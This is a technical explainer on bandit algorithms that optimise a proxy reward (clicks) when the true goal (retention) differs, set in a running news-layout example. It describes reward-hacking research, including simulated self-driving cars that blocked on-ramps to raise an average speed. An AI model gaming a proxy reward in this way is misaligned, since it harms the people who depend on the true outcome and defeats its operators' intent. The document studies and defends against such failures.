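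Targeting is risky when the operator is wrong about which cases are predictable. If every retained visitor clicked, the service could audit 31 per cent of clickers and 1 per cent of other visitors, and the same 200 audits would give a standard error of about 0.008 for layout 1. But in the test before launch, 16 of the 40 visitors whom layout 1 retained had not clicked. With those rates, the same audit plan gives a standard error of about 0.029, twice that of random auditing. Each audited non-clicker who was retained has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate by about 0.05, more than layout 1's entire retention rate. The best plan for those rates would audit about 15 per cent of clickers and 8 per cent of the others, and would be only 4 per cent more precise than random auditing.

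Some audits can evaluate several arms at once. Ao and colleagues tested four combinations of language model and prompt on 385 customer queries to a bank. All four had already classified every query, so one human label could score all four answers. The researchers needed an average of 222 labels to find a combination within one percentage point of the best when they drew queries at random, and 28 when they drew only from the 47 queries on which the combinations disagreed. A label on any other query would have given all four the same score. The news service cannot evaluate its layouts this way, because each visitor sees only one.

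### Three algorithms that use true outcomes

Three algorithms combine a proxy with measured outcomes while they are still choosing arms. Ao and colleagues developed PP-LUCB (prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bounds). *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MLA-UCB, a machine-learning-assisted upper-confidence-bound method. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) proposes the Audited Surrogate Bandit. In the table, δ is the permitted probability of error, ρ is the correlation between proxy and target within an arm, and N is the number of policies, each of which assigns a single arm to each context.

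| | PP-LUCB | MLA-UCB | Audited Surrogate Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Name the best arm and stop | Low true regret | Low true regret |
| Target outcomes | Audits on a share of plays | Every play | Exactly B audits in T rounds |
| Also requires | A minimum audit probability | A pool of proxy scores from before launch | A list of N policies |
| Chooses arms by | Confidence intervals | Upper confidence bounds | Weights on the policies |
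| Guarantee | The right arm with probability at least 1 − δ | Regret as if the reward variance were multiplied by 1 − ρ² | Regret of order √(K·T·ln N) · (1 + √(T/B)) |

### PP-LUCB and the cost of certainty

PP-LUCB keeps a corrected estimate and a confidence interval for every arm. In each cycle it plays the leader, which has the highest estimate, and the challenger, which has the highest upper limit among the other arms. It audits each play with probability at least p. It stops when the leader's lower limit exceeds every other arm's upper limit. The intervals hold at all times simultaneously, so checking them after every play does not increase the error probability.

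In its most successful test, PP-LUCB chose among three combinations of model and prompt for sorting support tickets by urgency. With audits on 10 per cent of plays and a limit of 200 plays, it found the best combination in all 40 trials. Ao and colleagues report a 90 per cent reduction in audit cost compared with auditing every play, which follows directly from the audit rate they chose. The score also included a penalty for long answers. All three combinations were about 85 per cent accurate, and the winner led by 0.17 because its answers were short. The firm could have measured the length of the answers without any audits.

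The stopping rule probably played no part in this result. With a minimum audit probability of 10 per cent, the published formula gives an interval of more than ±3 even if one arm receives all 200 plays, while the scores cover a range of about 1. By the same formula, certifying a lead of 0.17 would take more than 300,000 plays of each leading arm. The intervals are this wide because they allow for the worst case, in which a single audited residual is weighted by 1/p. The trials therefore show that the corrected estimate favoured the right arm after 200 plays, but they do not show that the algorithm could guarantee its choice. The later version of the paper reports a separate test with four configurations, in which none of 1,000 runs stopped within 2,000 rounds.

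The best option was harder to identify when the candidates performed similarly. On a benchmark of chatbot conversations, PP-LUCB identified the best of six models in 32 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for a random guess. In a test of ticket-routing designs, two of six configurations tied for first place. The algorithm chose one of them in 75 per cent of trials at an audit rate of 6 per cent, and in 85 per cent at an audit rate of 50 per cent. Every run reached its limit of 500 steps.

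Slow audits delay the decision further. To remain valid, the interval must widen on each side by the number of pending audits divided by p · n. If layout 1 has 2,000 plays and the service is waiting for 100 results at a 10 per cent audit rate, this adds 0.5. Since retention takes 60 days to measure, the service could not stop before most of its audits had returned.

### Removing luck with a biased proxy

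MLA-UCB uses the proxy for a different purpose. It sees the target outcome on every play, so it doesn't save any audits, but it can learn from fewer plays. Its estimate for an arm is

mean target outcome − λ · (mean proxy score of the arm's users − mean proxy score in the pool).

For the news service, the proxy could be a visitor's predicted loyalty, calculated from past visits. If the first visitors to see layout 2 had unusually high scores, some of the layout's early success was probably luck, and the algorithm lowers its estimate. The correction subtracts the average score in the pool from the average score of the arm's users. Both averages contain the same bias, so it cancels. The proxy can therefore be wrong by any amount, and by a different amount for each arm. Even a proxy that gives every arm the same score can help, although it can't be used to tell which arm is best.

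The algorithm fits λ from its own data, much as in the retention example, with an adjustment for the size of the pool. When proxy and target are jointly normal and the pool is large enough, Ji and colleagues prove that true regret is at most

Σ_a 2 · D_a · ln T / ln(1 + D_a²/(σ_a² · (1 − ρ_a²))),

plus terms that grow more slowly than ln T. Here D_a is the target gap of arm a, σ_a² is the variance of its target outcome and ρ_a is the correlation between proxy and target. For small gaps each term is close to 2 · σ_a² · (1 − ρ_a²) · ln T / D_a. A correlation of 0.31 therefore reduces regret by about 10 per cent, and a correlation of 0.8 by 64 per cent. They also prove that no algorithm that performs reasonably on every set of arms can improve on the leading term.

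The scores in the pool must have the same distribution as those collected during the run. Clicks therefore can't serve as the proxy for a new layout, because nobody has clicked on it before launch, but scores that depend only on the visitor can. Ji and colleagues report lower regret than the ordinary upper-confidence-bound method in simulations and in applications to language-model selection and video recommendation. The advantage grew with the size of the pool and, in the simulations, with the correlation.

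### Learning with a fixed number of audits

The Audited Surrogate Bandit fits the news service's problem most closely because it minimises true regret with a limited number of audits. Each round has five steps.

1. It draws an arm according to the current weights on the policies, with some extra exploration among the arms that those policies recommend.
2. It sets a provisional audit probability that is higher when the result would do more to separate the policies. If all policies choose the same arm, an audit would not help to compare them.
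3. After seeing the proxy reward, it raises the probability if the target outcome is still hard to predict and lowers it if the outcome is nearly certain.
4. It decides at random whether to audit, then calculates a corrected reward with the formula given earlier, using a fitted prediction in place of the raw proxy.
5. It raises the weights of policies that the corrected reward favours.

Lee and Kosorok prove that, with high probability, regret compared with the best policy on the list is of order

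√(K · T · ln N) · (1 + √(T/B)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if the fitted prediction is wrong. For T = 100,000, the last factor is 11 with 1,000 audits, about 4.2 with 10,000, and 2 when the algorithm audits every round. Ten times as many audits therefore reduce the bound by a factor of about 2.6. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) on every problem, apart from logarithmic terms.

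If the news service lists three policies, each of which always shows one layout, √(K · T · ln N) is about 574. With 1,000 audits, the bound is about 6,300 retained visitors, ignoring constant factors, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 6,000. Like other worst-case bounds, this one allows for arms that are very hard to tell apart. The service's layouts are easier to distinguish, since the gap between layouts 1 and 2 would be about three standard errors if the service divided 1,000 random audits equally among the three layouts.

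Seeing the proxy before deciding whether to audit can greatly reduce regret, even if the proxy does not favour any arm. Lee and Kosorok construct a two-armed problem in which most target outcomes are uninformative, but a rare signal marks the rounds whose outcome would reveal the better arm. An algorithm that sees the signal can wait for one such round and audit it, so its expected regret is at most one half. An algorithm that must decide beforehand will probably miss these rounds, and can lose at least T/(8B) over T rounds with B audits, which is 12.5 for 1,000 audits in 100,000 rounds.

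In simulations with 100,000 rounds, 3,000 audits, 8 arms and 256 policies, the full method had lower regret than versions that chose audits using only step 2 or only step 3. It also did better than auditing at random or auditing the first 3,000 rounds. Lee and Kosorok then used records from a video service, with a viewing time above seven seconds as the proxy and the share of the video watched as the target. They compared the full method only with the version that omitted step 3. The difference was clearest when the algorithms audited 4 to 8 per cent of rounds. With fewer audits, the initial learning phase used up most of them, and with more, both versions learned well. This experiment tests only the contribution of step 3, and does not measure how much audits improve on learning from viewing time alone.

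### How many audits to buy

The √(T/B) term gives a rough way to set an audit budget. Suppose one unit of the target outcome is worth v and one audit costs c. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the audits cost c · B and the regret they leave costs v · T · √(K · ln N / B). The sum is smallest when

B = (v · T · √(K · ln N) / (2c))^(2/3).

The best number of audits grows more slowly than traffic. A service with eight times as many visitors should run four times as many audits, which halves the share of visitors it audits. If a retained visitor is worth as much as ten audits, the formula gives about 9,400 audits for the news service's 100,000 visitors. Because the calculation relies on a worst-case bound, a service that knows its arms differ widely can run far fewer.

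### Thompson sampling with audited outcomes

None of these three guarantees applies to Thompson sampling, because PP-LUCB and MLA-UCB choose arms by confidence bounds and the Audited Surrogate Bandit reweights policies. But Thompson sampling needs only a posterior over each arm's target mean, and the corrected estimate could provide a simple one.

1. After each play, calculate the corrected reward from the fitted prediction, the audit probability and the audit result, if there is one.
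2. For each arm, take the average corrected reward and estimate its standard error.
3. Combine these with a normal prior to get a normal posterior for the arm's target mean.
4. Draw a value from each posterior and play the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose layouts 1 and 2 have each had 2,000 plays and 200 audits, and the estimates match the true rates. With a fitted coefficient and a weak prior, layout 1's draw would exceed layout 2's about 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.98 per cent if the algorithm used the clicks from the same plays as its reward.

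This approximation is weakest early in the run. After 20 audits of layout 2, there is about a 12 per cent chance that none of the audited visitors stayed. The estimated mean and variance could then both be close to zero, and the algorithm might abandon the layout on too little evidence. Fan and Glynn found that underestimating the variance is very damaging to upper-confidence-bound algorithms. The estimate is also unbiased only for a fixed number of plays, whereas Thompson sampling stops playing an arm after bad results. It then collects no more audits of that arm unless a fixed share of plays is random.

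For yes-or-no outcomes, the service can avoid the approximation by giving each layout three Beta posteriors: one for its click rate ν_a, one for the retention rate s_1 of its clickers and one for the retention rate s_0 of its other visitors. In each round the algorithm draws all three rates and calculates

μ_a = ν_a · s_1 + (1 − ν_a) · s_0.

Every visitor updates the click rate, and audited visitors also update one of the retention rates. If the audit probability depends only on the history, the layout and whether the visitor clicked, Bayes' rule needs no weights, because the audits are a random sample within each group. Each layout needs its own retention rates, because clickers stay at different rates under different layouts.

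Russo and Van Roy's prior-averaged bound extends to this exact posterior. Their proof limits the squared expected regret of a round to K/2 times the information that the target outcome would provide about the best arm. If every play has an audit probability of at least π, the algorithm expects to gain at least π times that information. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so true regret averaged over the prior is at most

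√(K · H(A*) · T / (2π)).

For three layouts that are equally likely to be best, the bound is 406 retained visitors if the service audits everyone, about 1,280 if it audits 10 per cent and about 4,060 if it audits 1 per cent. The penalty for auditing fewer visitors has the same √(T/B) form as in the bound for the Audited Surrogate Bandit. The bound requires that audit results arrive immediately and that the prior is correct, including the prior on how retention among clickers varies between layouts.

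The published Spotify method is similar to this approach because its posterior for the target mean uses both early signals and complete outcomes. However, Spotify eventually observes every outcome and never has to choose which ones to measure. Neither the papers on PP-LUCB, MLA-UCB and the Audited Surrogate Bandit nor the averaged bound proves that Thompson sampling with selective audits has logarithmic true regret for a fixed set of arms, or that the normal approximation is safe. The averaged bound also does not cover a service that waits 60 days for each audit.

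## Limiting how far a proxy is optimised

Some operators cannot measure enough target outcomes to correct the proxy, or must act before the first results arrive. They can still limit how closely the algorithm follows the proxy, but every such limit leads to worse target outcomes when the proxy was right.

### Early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues found in their experiments that the true reward rose and then fell, and they explain this pattern geometrically. In a bandit, a policy gives each arm a share of the plays. With three arms, the possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is the policy of always playing one arm. Expected proxy reward rises fastest in one direction across the triangle, and expected true reward in another. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. When the path reaches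 an edge, one arm's share is zero, so the path has to turn and follow the edge, which may lower the true reward.

With the news service's original rates, the angle is 131 degrees, so retention falls from the first step. If layouts 1, 2 and 3 instead retained 8, 10 and 2 per cent of visitors, with click rates unchanged, the angle would be 44 degrees. Starting from equal shares, the steepest path would then move visitors from layout 3 to layout 1 until layout 3 had none, and retention would rise from 6.7 to 8.7 per cent. The path would next move visitors from layout 2 to layout 1, and retention would fall to 8 per cent.

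The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit θ, of at most 90 degrees, on the angle between proxy and target. Let G be the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction. The operator stops before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < G · sin θ.

A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy by G · cos φ per unit of distance. The target's direction could be another θ away, so the step is certain not to lower the target only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ. In the example, G is 0.071 and moving along the edge raises the proxy by 0.035 per unit of distance, half as much, so φ is about 60 degrees. The rule therefore stops at the edge if θ is more than 30 degrees.

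The cosine of the angle equals the correlation between the arms' proxy means and target means, so the operator needs evidence about the target to set θ. The rule may allow as much damage as having no rule if θ is too small, and it stops sooner than necessary if θ is too large.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in simulated mazes, decision trees and random environments. They had constructed both the proxy and the true reward, so they knew the angle between them. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every run, but stopping early also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle could fall, when most of the others would still be rising. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

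Early stopping in a bandit means capping the proxy-best arm's share of play, here at two thirds, and giving the rest to layout 2. Freezing the posterior isn't enough, because the operator can still put all play on the leading arm.

With many arms, the operator can spread play over the top tenth of the proxy ranking instead of playing only the leader. This is a simple quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising a reward. In the earlier example of 100 arms, where 1 per cent had a fault that hugely inflated their proxy means, the leader's expected target value was 1.09, while a random arm from the top ten would average about 1.6. If no arm were faulty, however, the leader would average 2.51 and the top ten only 1.73.

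Later work supports limited optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves Goldilocks' law, which states that however little information about the true reward a designer can communicate, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. The theorem shows that such a limit exists, but an operator would still have to find it. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for jointly normal targets and biases showed that a vanishing correlation is not a reliable signal to stop either.

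### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

An operator may already have a policy that works tolerably well. Developers of language models often start from such a reference policy and subtract from the proxy reward a penalty for moving away from it. Wang and colleagues describe the usual penalty as proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee for a different penalty. In a bandit, let q_a be arm a's share under the new policy and q⁰_a its share under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between proxy means and target means across the arms, weighted by the reference shares, and let σ_ν and σ_μ be the corresponding standard deviations. If r is positive,

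target gain / σ_μ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_ν − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and χ² = Σ_a q_a²/q⁰_a − 1 measures the distance from it. The proof has three steps.

1. In standard units, the proxy equals r times the target plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target under the reference policy.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to the new policy raises the average remainder by at most √χ².
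3. Any proxy gain beyond what the remainder can supply must come from the target.

The operator should therefore maximise proxy reward minus σ_ν · √(1 − r²) · √χ². *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that shows why this can work. A reference policy chooses three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Proxy reward and true value have a correlation of 0.88 under the reference policy, but the proxy ranks the worst output first. Always choosing that output would gain 0.09 of proxy reward with a penalty of 0.24, while always choosing the best output would gain 0.07 with a penalty of 0.03, so the penalised objective favours the best output.

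The penalty works here because the error is in an output that the reference policy rarely chooses. The next table shows both safeguards applied to the news service, with equal shares as the reference policy. The operator assumes a correlation of 0.72, or an angle of 44 degrees. The last three columns give retention under three sets of true rates for layouts 1, 2 and 3.

| Policy | Shares of layouts 1, 2, 3 | Rates 8, 10, 2% | Rates 12, 10, 8% | Original rates 4, 10, 8% |
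|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33, 33, 33% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Early stopping | 67, 33, 0% | 8.7% | 11.3% | 6.0% |
| Penalty | 80, 20, 0% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Always layout 1 | 100, 0, 0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The assumed correlation is correct for the first set of rates, and both safeguards beat full optimisation. In the middle set, the proxy ranks the layouts perfectly, and the safeguards retain about 670 and 400 fewer visitors per 100,000 than full optimisation does. With the original rates, the correlation is −0.65, so neither guarantee applies, and both safeguards do worse than choosing at random. Clicks and retention are positively correlated across individual visitors, but the theorem depends on their correlation across layouts.

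When the reference policy gives every arm an equal share, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement under the same condition as the early-stopping rule, except that the condition applies to the whole move from the reference policy instead of to each step. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of choosing the policy that does best in the worst case across all rewards with the assumed correlation to the proxy. In this example, that policy matches the early-stopping policy if the spread of the retention rates is held fixed.

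Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small grid world and on a chatbot. In all five, optimising the proxy without a penalty made the true reward far worse than the reference policy's. With the best penalty, set to its best strength in each environment, the insulin controller achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but the pandemic controller only about 21 per cent. An operator could not identify the best strength without measuring the true reward, but performance held up over a fairly wide range of strengths.

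The reference policy has to try every arm the operator might want to adopt. If the service had always used layout 3, χ² would be infinite for any policy that played another layout. The penalty would keep the service on layout 3 permanently, even though layout 2 is better on both measures.

### Conservative bandits

A business that wants to try new arms may care less about its mix of arms than about its total reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue while it experiments. They require that at every time t,

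expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ_0 · t,

where μ_0 is the mean reward of the baseline arm and α is the fraction that the company can afford to lose.

Conservative UCB tracks the surplus over this minimum as a budget. Each round, it finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound and calculates a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after playing that arm. If the estimate is negative, it plays the baseline arm instead, which adds α · μ_0 to the budget.

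With K arms besides the baseline, the constraint adds a term of order K/(α · μ_0) to worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an increase of this order. A simpler method, which plays only the baseline until the budget covers any later loss, multiplies the regret instead of adding to it.

In Wu and colleagues' example, the proxy and the target are the same because every click earns money, but they differ for the news service. Suppose layout 3 is the baseline and α is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.18 clicks per visitor or a retention rate of 0.072. The table shows how one play of each layout changes the budget when the constraint uses clicks and when it uses retention.

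| Layout | Budget in clicks | Budget in retained visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.12 | −0.032 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| 3 | +0.02 | +0.008 |

A safety constraint measured in clicks never keeps the algorithm from settling on layout 1, because each play of that layout makes the budget larger. Early caution only delays the move. After that, clicks are 50 per cent above the baseline, so the operator would see the constraint satisfied by a wide margin even though retention is 50 per cent below the baseline.

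A constraint on retention limits the damage. If the algorithm still maximises clicks, it can show layout 1 to one visitor in five and layout 3 to the rest, which retains exactly 7.2 per cent. That is far better than 4 per cent, but it is below the baseline by the full amount the constraint allows. That allowance was intended for exploration, but if the reward is wrong, the loss is permanent.

Other papers vary this constraint. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) replaces the baseline arm with a baseline policy that can depend on context. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received instead of their expected values. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to meet the minimum. This last version would exclude no layout if the minimum were set on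 clicks. If it were set on retention, layout 1 would be excluded entirely, and an algorithm that maximised clicks would then settle on layout 2.

The constraint can reduce the number of retained visitors even when the algorithm learns from retention itself. Conservative UCB treats a new layout as though it retained nobody until its lower confidence limit rises above zero. With α = 0.1, the algorithm must play layout 3 nine times for each trial of such a layout. With the simplest of the published confidence intervals and an error probability of 1 in 100,000, the lower limit for layout 2 would stay at zero for about 7,800 plays. The service would therefore show layout 3 to about 90,000 of its 100,000 visitors and retain about 1,800 fewer visitors than if it had shown them layout 2. Intervals designed for yes-or-no outcomes would shorten this period.

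### Guardrail outcomes

If retention takes too long to measure, the service can put a constraint on an outcome it can measure sooner. In the earlier example, 5, 20 and 15 per cent of visitors returned within a week under layouts 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the service maximises clicks but drops any layout with a return rate below 12 per cent. This removes layout 1, and the algorithm settles on layout 2, the target-best arm.

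The guardrail has to apply to each layout separately. If the 12 per cent minimum applied only to the average return rate, the algorithm could show layout 1 to 53 per cent of visitors and layout 2 to the rest. Retention would then be 6.8 per cent, lower than if the algorithm chose layouts at random.

A guardrail leads to the target-best arm only if that arm passes and every arm with a higher proxy mean fails. An arm can therefore pass while causing harm that the guardrail doesn't measure. Layout 5, which asks for payment in week three, has a first-week return rate of 25 per cent but retains only 5 per cent of visitors. If its click rate were 0.28, it would pass the guardrail and beat layout 2 on clicks. The service would then lose 0.05 retained visitors per round, compared with 0.06 if it had no guardrail and settled on layout 1.

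A guardrail may need to be specific to the harm it is meant to prevent. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations rewarded self-driving cars for raising the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. A limit on the longest wait would have prevented this, but a limit on collisions would not. The designers would have had to think of the right limit beforehand. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. This objection is weaker for harms that an operator already knows about, since setting a limit on each is easier than choosing its exact weight in a combined reward.

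A guardrail can also exclude a good arm. Layout 3 has a true return rate of 15 per cent, but if the service tested it on 400 visitors, the observed rate would fall below 12 per cent about 5 per cent of the time. If the proxy had been right, excluding the proxy-best arm would reduce the target reward in every later round by that arm's whole lead.

### When no safeguard is needed

A proxy would need no safeguard if improving it could never make the target worse. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair of rewards unhackable, and whether a pair is unhackable depends on which policies are allowed. When all random policies are allowed, two rewards that both vary are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way.

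In the bandit version of the proof, if the two rewards are unhackable, they share a best arm and a worst arm. Mixing these arms in different proportions produces every value between the extremes on each reward, so any other policy has the same proxy value as one mixture and the same target value as a possibly different one. If the two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. Each policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

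Allowing only policies with high proxy reward does not make the proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the maximum proxy reward, and for the set of all policies that play one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. The theorem applies whenever the operator can vary the shares of play slightly in every direction, so a cap on one arm's share limits the damage, but the proxy can still be hacked.

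A finite set of policies is a more favourable case. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, there is a second reward that is unhackable with respect to the first, is not constant over the set and ranks the policies differently. In a small bandit, the operator can consider only the K policies that always play a single arm. Two rewards are then unhackable if they do not rank any pair of arms in strictly opposite orders. A pair may be tied under one reward but not the other.

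For the news service, a proxy that scored layouts 2 and 3 as 1 and layout 1 as 0 would pass this test, because switching from one layout to another could never raise the score and lower retention. The guarantee would fail if the service could mix layouts. Showing layout 2 to 95 per cent of visitors and layout 1 to the rest scores 0.95 and retains 9.7 per cent, while always showing layout 3 scores 1 and retains 8 per cent. The proxy also gives no reason to prefer layout 2 to layout 3, although layout 2 retains more visitors.

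Clicks fail even the easier test because they rank layout 1 above both of the others. Clicks and retention rank the remaining two arms the same way, so with layout 1 removed, they also rank every mixture of those arms the same way. An effective guardrail can therefore make a hackable proxy safe to maximise. This is less likely with more arms. If the proxy's ranking of K arms were unrelated to the target's and neither had ties, the rankings would agree completely with probability 1/K!, which is one in six for three arms and one in 120 for five.

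### Restraint or measurement

Each safeguard depends on a number that describes the target: the angle, the correlation, the baseline's retention or the right threshold for a guardrail. An operator who has measured the target well enough to set that number can often use the same data to choose a better arm. With the original rates, capping layout 1 at two thirds of visitors would lose 4,000 retained visitors over the run. The 3,000-visitor random test described earlier would lose about 80 and show clearly that layout 1 was the worst. Even if the service then wrongly chose layout 3 over layout 2, it would lose only about 2,000 more.

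Measurement also avoids the loss from restraint when the proxy was right, because the operator can lift the limit once the results confirm the ranking. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that optimises the proxy until the stopping rule applies, measures the true reward to improve the proxy, and then continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the measurements can be as accurate as necessary. In the example with retention rates of 8, 10 and 2 per cent, the rule first applies when layout 3 has no visitors left. The service then needs to compare only layouts 1 and 2, which takes about 3,700 measured outcomes per layout, as in the earlier comparison of rates of 8 and 10 per cent.

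Restraint is most justified while no measurements are available or when a mistake cannot be undone. If all 100,000 visitors arrived within 60 days, the random test would finish too late to help any of them. Early stopping can perform worse than ordinary optimisation, so Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential. If the news service gave the layouts equal shares of visitors during the first 60 days, it would lose about 0.027 retained visitors per round, compared with 0.06 for layout 1. It would also get the randomised data needed to choose a layout afterwards.

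## Detecting a wrong reward in a running bandit

After launch, the operator has to keep comparing the layouts' clicks with their retention. The running algorithm supplies some of the data for this, but the least about the layouts it has rejected.

### Why good performance hides the fault

By the play-count formula, the news service's algorithm shows layout 2, which retains the most visitors, to about 1,870 of the first 100,000 visitors. It shows layout 2 to only ln 10 / 0.0062, or about 370, of the next 900,000, which is about one in 2,400.

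A larger error in the proxy leaves even less evidence. If layout 1 had a click rate of 0.50 instead of 0.30, the formula would give only 88 plays of layout 2 in 100,000 rounds. A comparison of retention rates would then miss the gap between 0.04 and 0.10 about half the time.

Low regret and accurate estimates conflict in general. Estimating an arm's mean to within e takes on the order of 1/e² plays, and each play of an inferior arm adds that arm's proxy gap to the regret. *Beyond ATE* (2025) proves a lower bound on any adaptive policy's estimation error in terms of its cumulative regret, and *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a similar trade-off when one user's treatment affects other users. The news service's regret is measured in clicks, but having few plays of the rejected layouts makes every estimate about them less accurate, including their retention rates.

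Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, describe a university course in which Thompson sampling chose among three kinds of help with homework problems and learned from students' ratings. It gave 60 students a worked solution, 6 a hint and 2 only the answer. The worked solution had the highest average rating, but the instructor could not conclude that it was better than the other two. The researchers had counted each rating ten times to make the algorithm adapt faster, which made the imbalance worse.

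### How many users a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number of users needed in each of two equal groups is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [μ_1(1 − μ_1) + μ_2(1 − μ_2)] / (μ_1 − μ_2)².

Distinguishing a retention rate of 0.04 from 0.10 takes about 280 users per arm, while distinguishing 0.09 from 0.10 takes about 13,500, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

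In the original example, layout 2 was played 1,870 times and layout 1 far more often. With that much data, the service could reliably detect a gap in retention as small as about 0.02, so it could easily detect the actual gap of 0.06. But someone would have to compare the layouts' retention rates, because the algorithm never does.

The service cannot detect a gap of 0.01 in practice. Even with unlimited plays of layout 1, it would need about 7,100 plays of layout 2. According to the play-count formula, Thompson sampling would take about 10^19 rounds to play layout 2 that many times.

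### What an exploration floor buys

An exploration floor reserves a fixed share of rounds for random choice. With a floor of 10 per cent and three layouts, the probability of showing layout a is

p_a = 0.9 · (probability under Thompson sampling) + 0.1/3.

Over 100,000 rounds, each layout gets about 3,300 random plays. This is just enough to tell 0.08 from 0.10, which takes about 3,200 plays per layout. To tell 0.09 from 0.10, the service would need to raise the floor to about 40 per cent or wait for 400,000 visitors. Layout 3 gains the most, because Thompson sampling alone would play it only about 450 times. The floor gives each layout the same number of random plays regardless of the size of the proxy gap, and spreads them evenly over the run.

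If the proxy were right and layout 1 retained 12 per cent of its visitors, the 10,000 random rounds would lose 200 retained visitors, compared with 55 for the whole run of Thompson sampling without a floor. Over a million rounds, the losses would be 2,000 and 66. A fixed floor makes regret grow in proportion to T, so the logarithmic guarantee no longer applies to the whole system. With the original rates, where the proxy is wrong, the same 10,000 rounds would retain about 330 more visitors than layout 1 would have.

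Liang and Bojinov (2023), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, let the random share δ_t shrink over time. In round t, the expected extra loss is δ_t times the difference between the bandit's expected reward and the average over all arms. Their guarantees hold if δ_t falls more slowly than 1/t^(1/4). With δ_t = 1/t^0.24, about 8,300 of the first 100,000 rounds are random, and about 48,000 of the first million. This schedule suits a question the operator needs to answer once. A proxy can go wrong at any time, so the service should keep the share at or above a fixed minimum, which Liang and Bojinov also suggest.

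Some designs explore more when the arms look similar. *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) describes one for two arms. The design draws a success rate from each arm's posterior and picks an arm at random if the draws differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise it draws again and follows Thompson sampling. In simulations with 785 participants, success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, and a threshold of 0.125, it had 78.5 per cent power, nearly as much as random assignment, and put 69 per cent of participants on the better arm.

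That method works well when the reward is what we want to maximize, but it explores in the wrong place when the reward may be wrong, because it stops the extra exploration when the gap in clicks is large. It would therefore fail to check a layout that gained many clicks by misleading readers.

### Why ordinary averages fail

In adaptively collected data, an arm's average observed reward tends to underestimate its true mean. The algorithm plays an arm less after an unlucky start, so it collects too little data to correct the low estimate, whereas after a lucky start it plays the arm more and the extra data brings the high estimate down.

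Williams and colleagues measured the effect in 5,000 simulated experiments for each setting, with two arms and 785 participants. They applied a Wald test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated standard error. They set both arms' success rates to 0.50 to measure false positives, and to 0.55 and 0.45 to measure power.

| Assignment | Test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
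| Uniform random | Wald | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling | Wald | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| Thompson sampling | Wald with inverse-probability weights | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| Thompson sampling | Wald with simulated thresholds | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% random, otherwise greedy | Wald | 6.3% | 39.2% |

Under Thompson sampling, the estimate for the worse arm averaged 0.405 instead of 0.45. Weighting removed most of this bias but made the estimates noisier. The simulated thresholds, which came from running Thompson sampling many times on equal arms, controlled false positives but greatly reduced power. In the last row, the 10 per cent floor guaranteed the lower-ranked arm only about 39 participants. An operator should therefore set a floor by the number of random plays it will supply rather than by its percentage.

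The algorithm's confidence cannot replace a test. When the arms were equal, a third of the Thompson sampling runs still ended with one arm having at least a 0.9 probability of being chosen.

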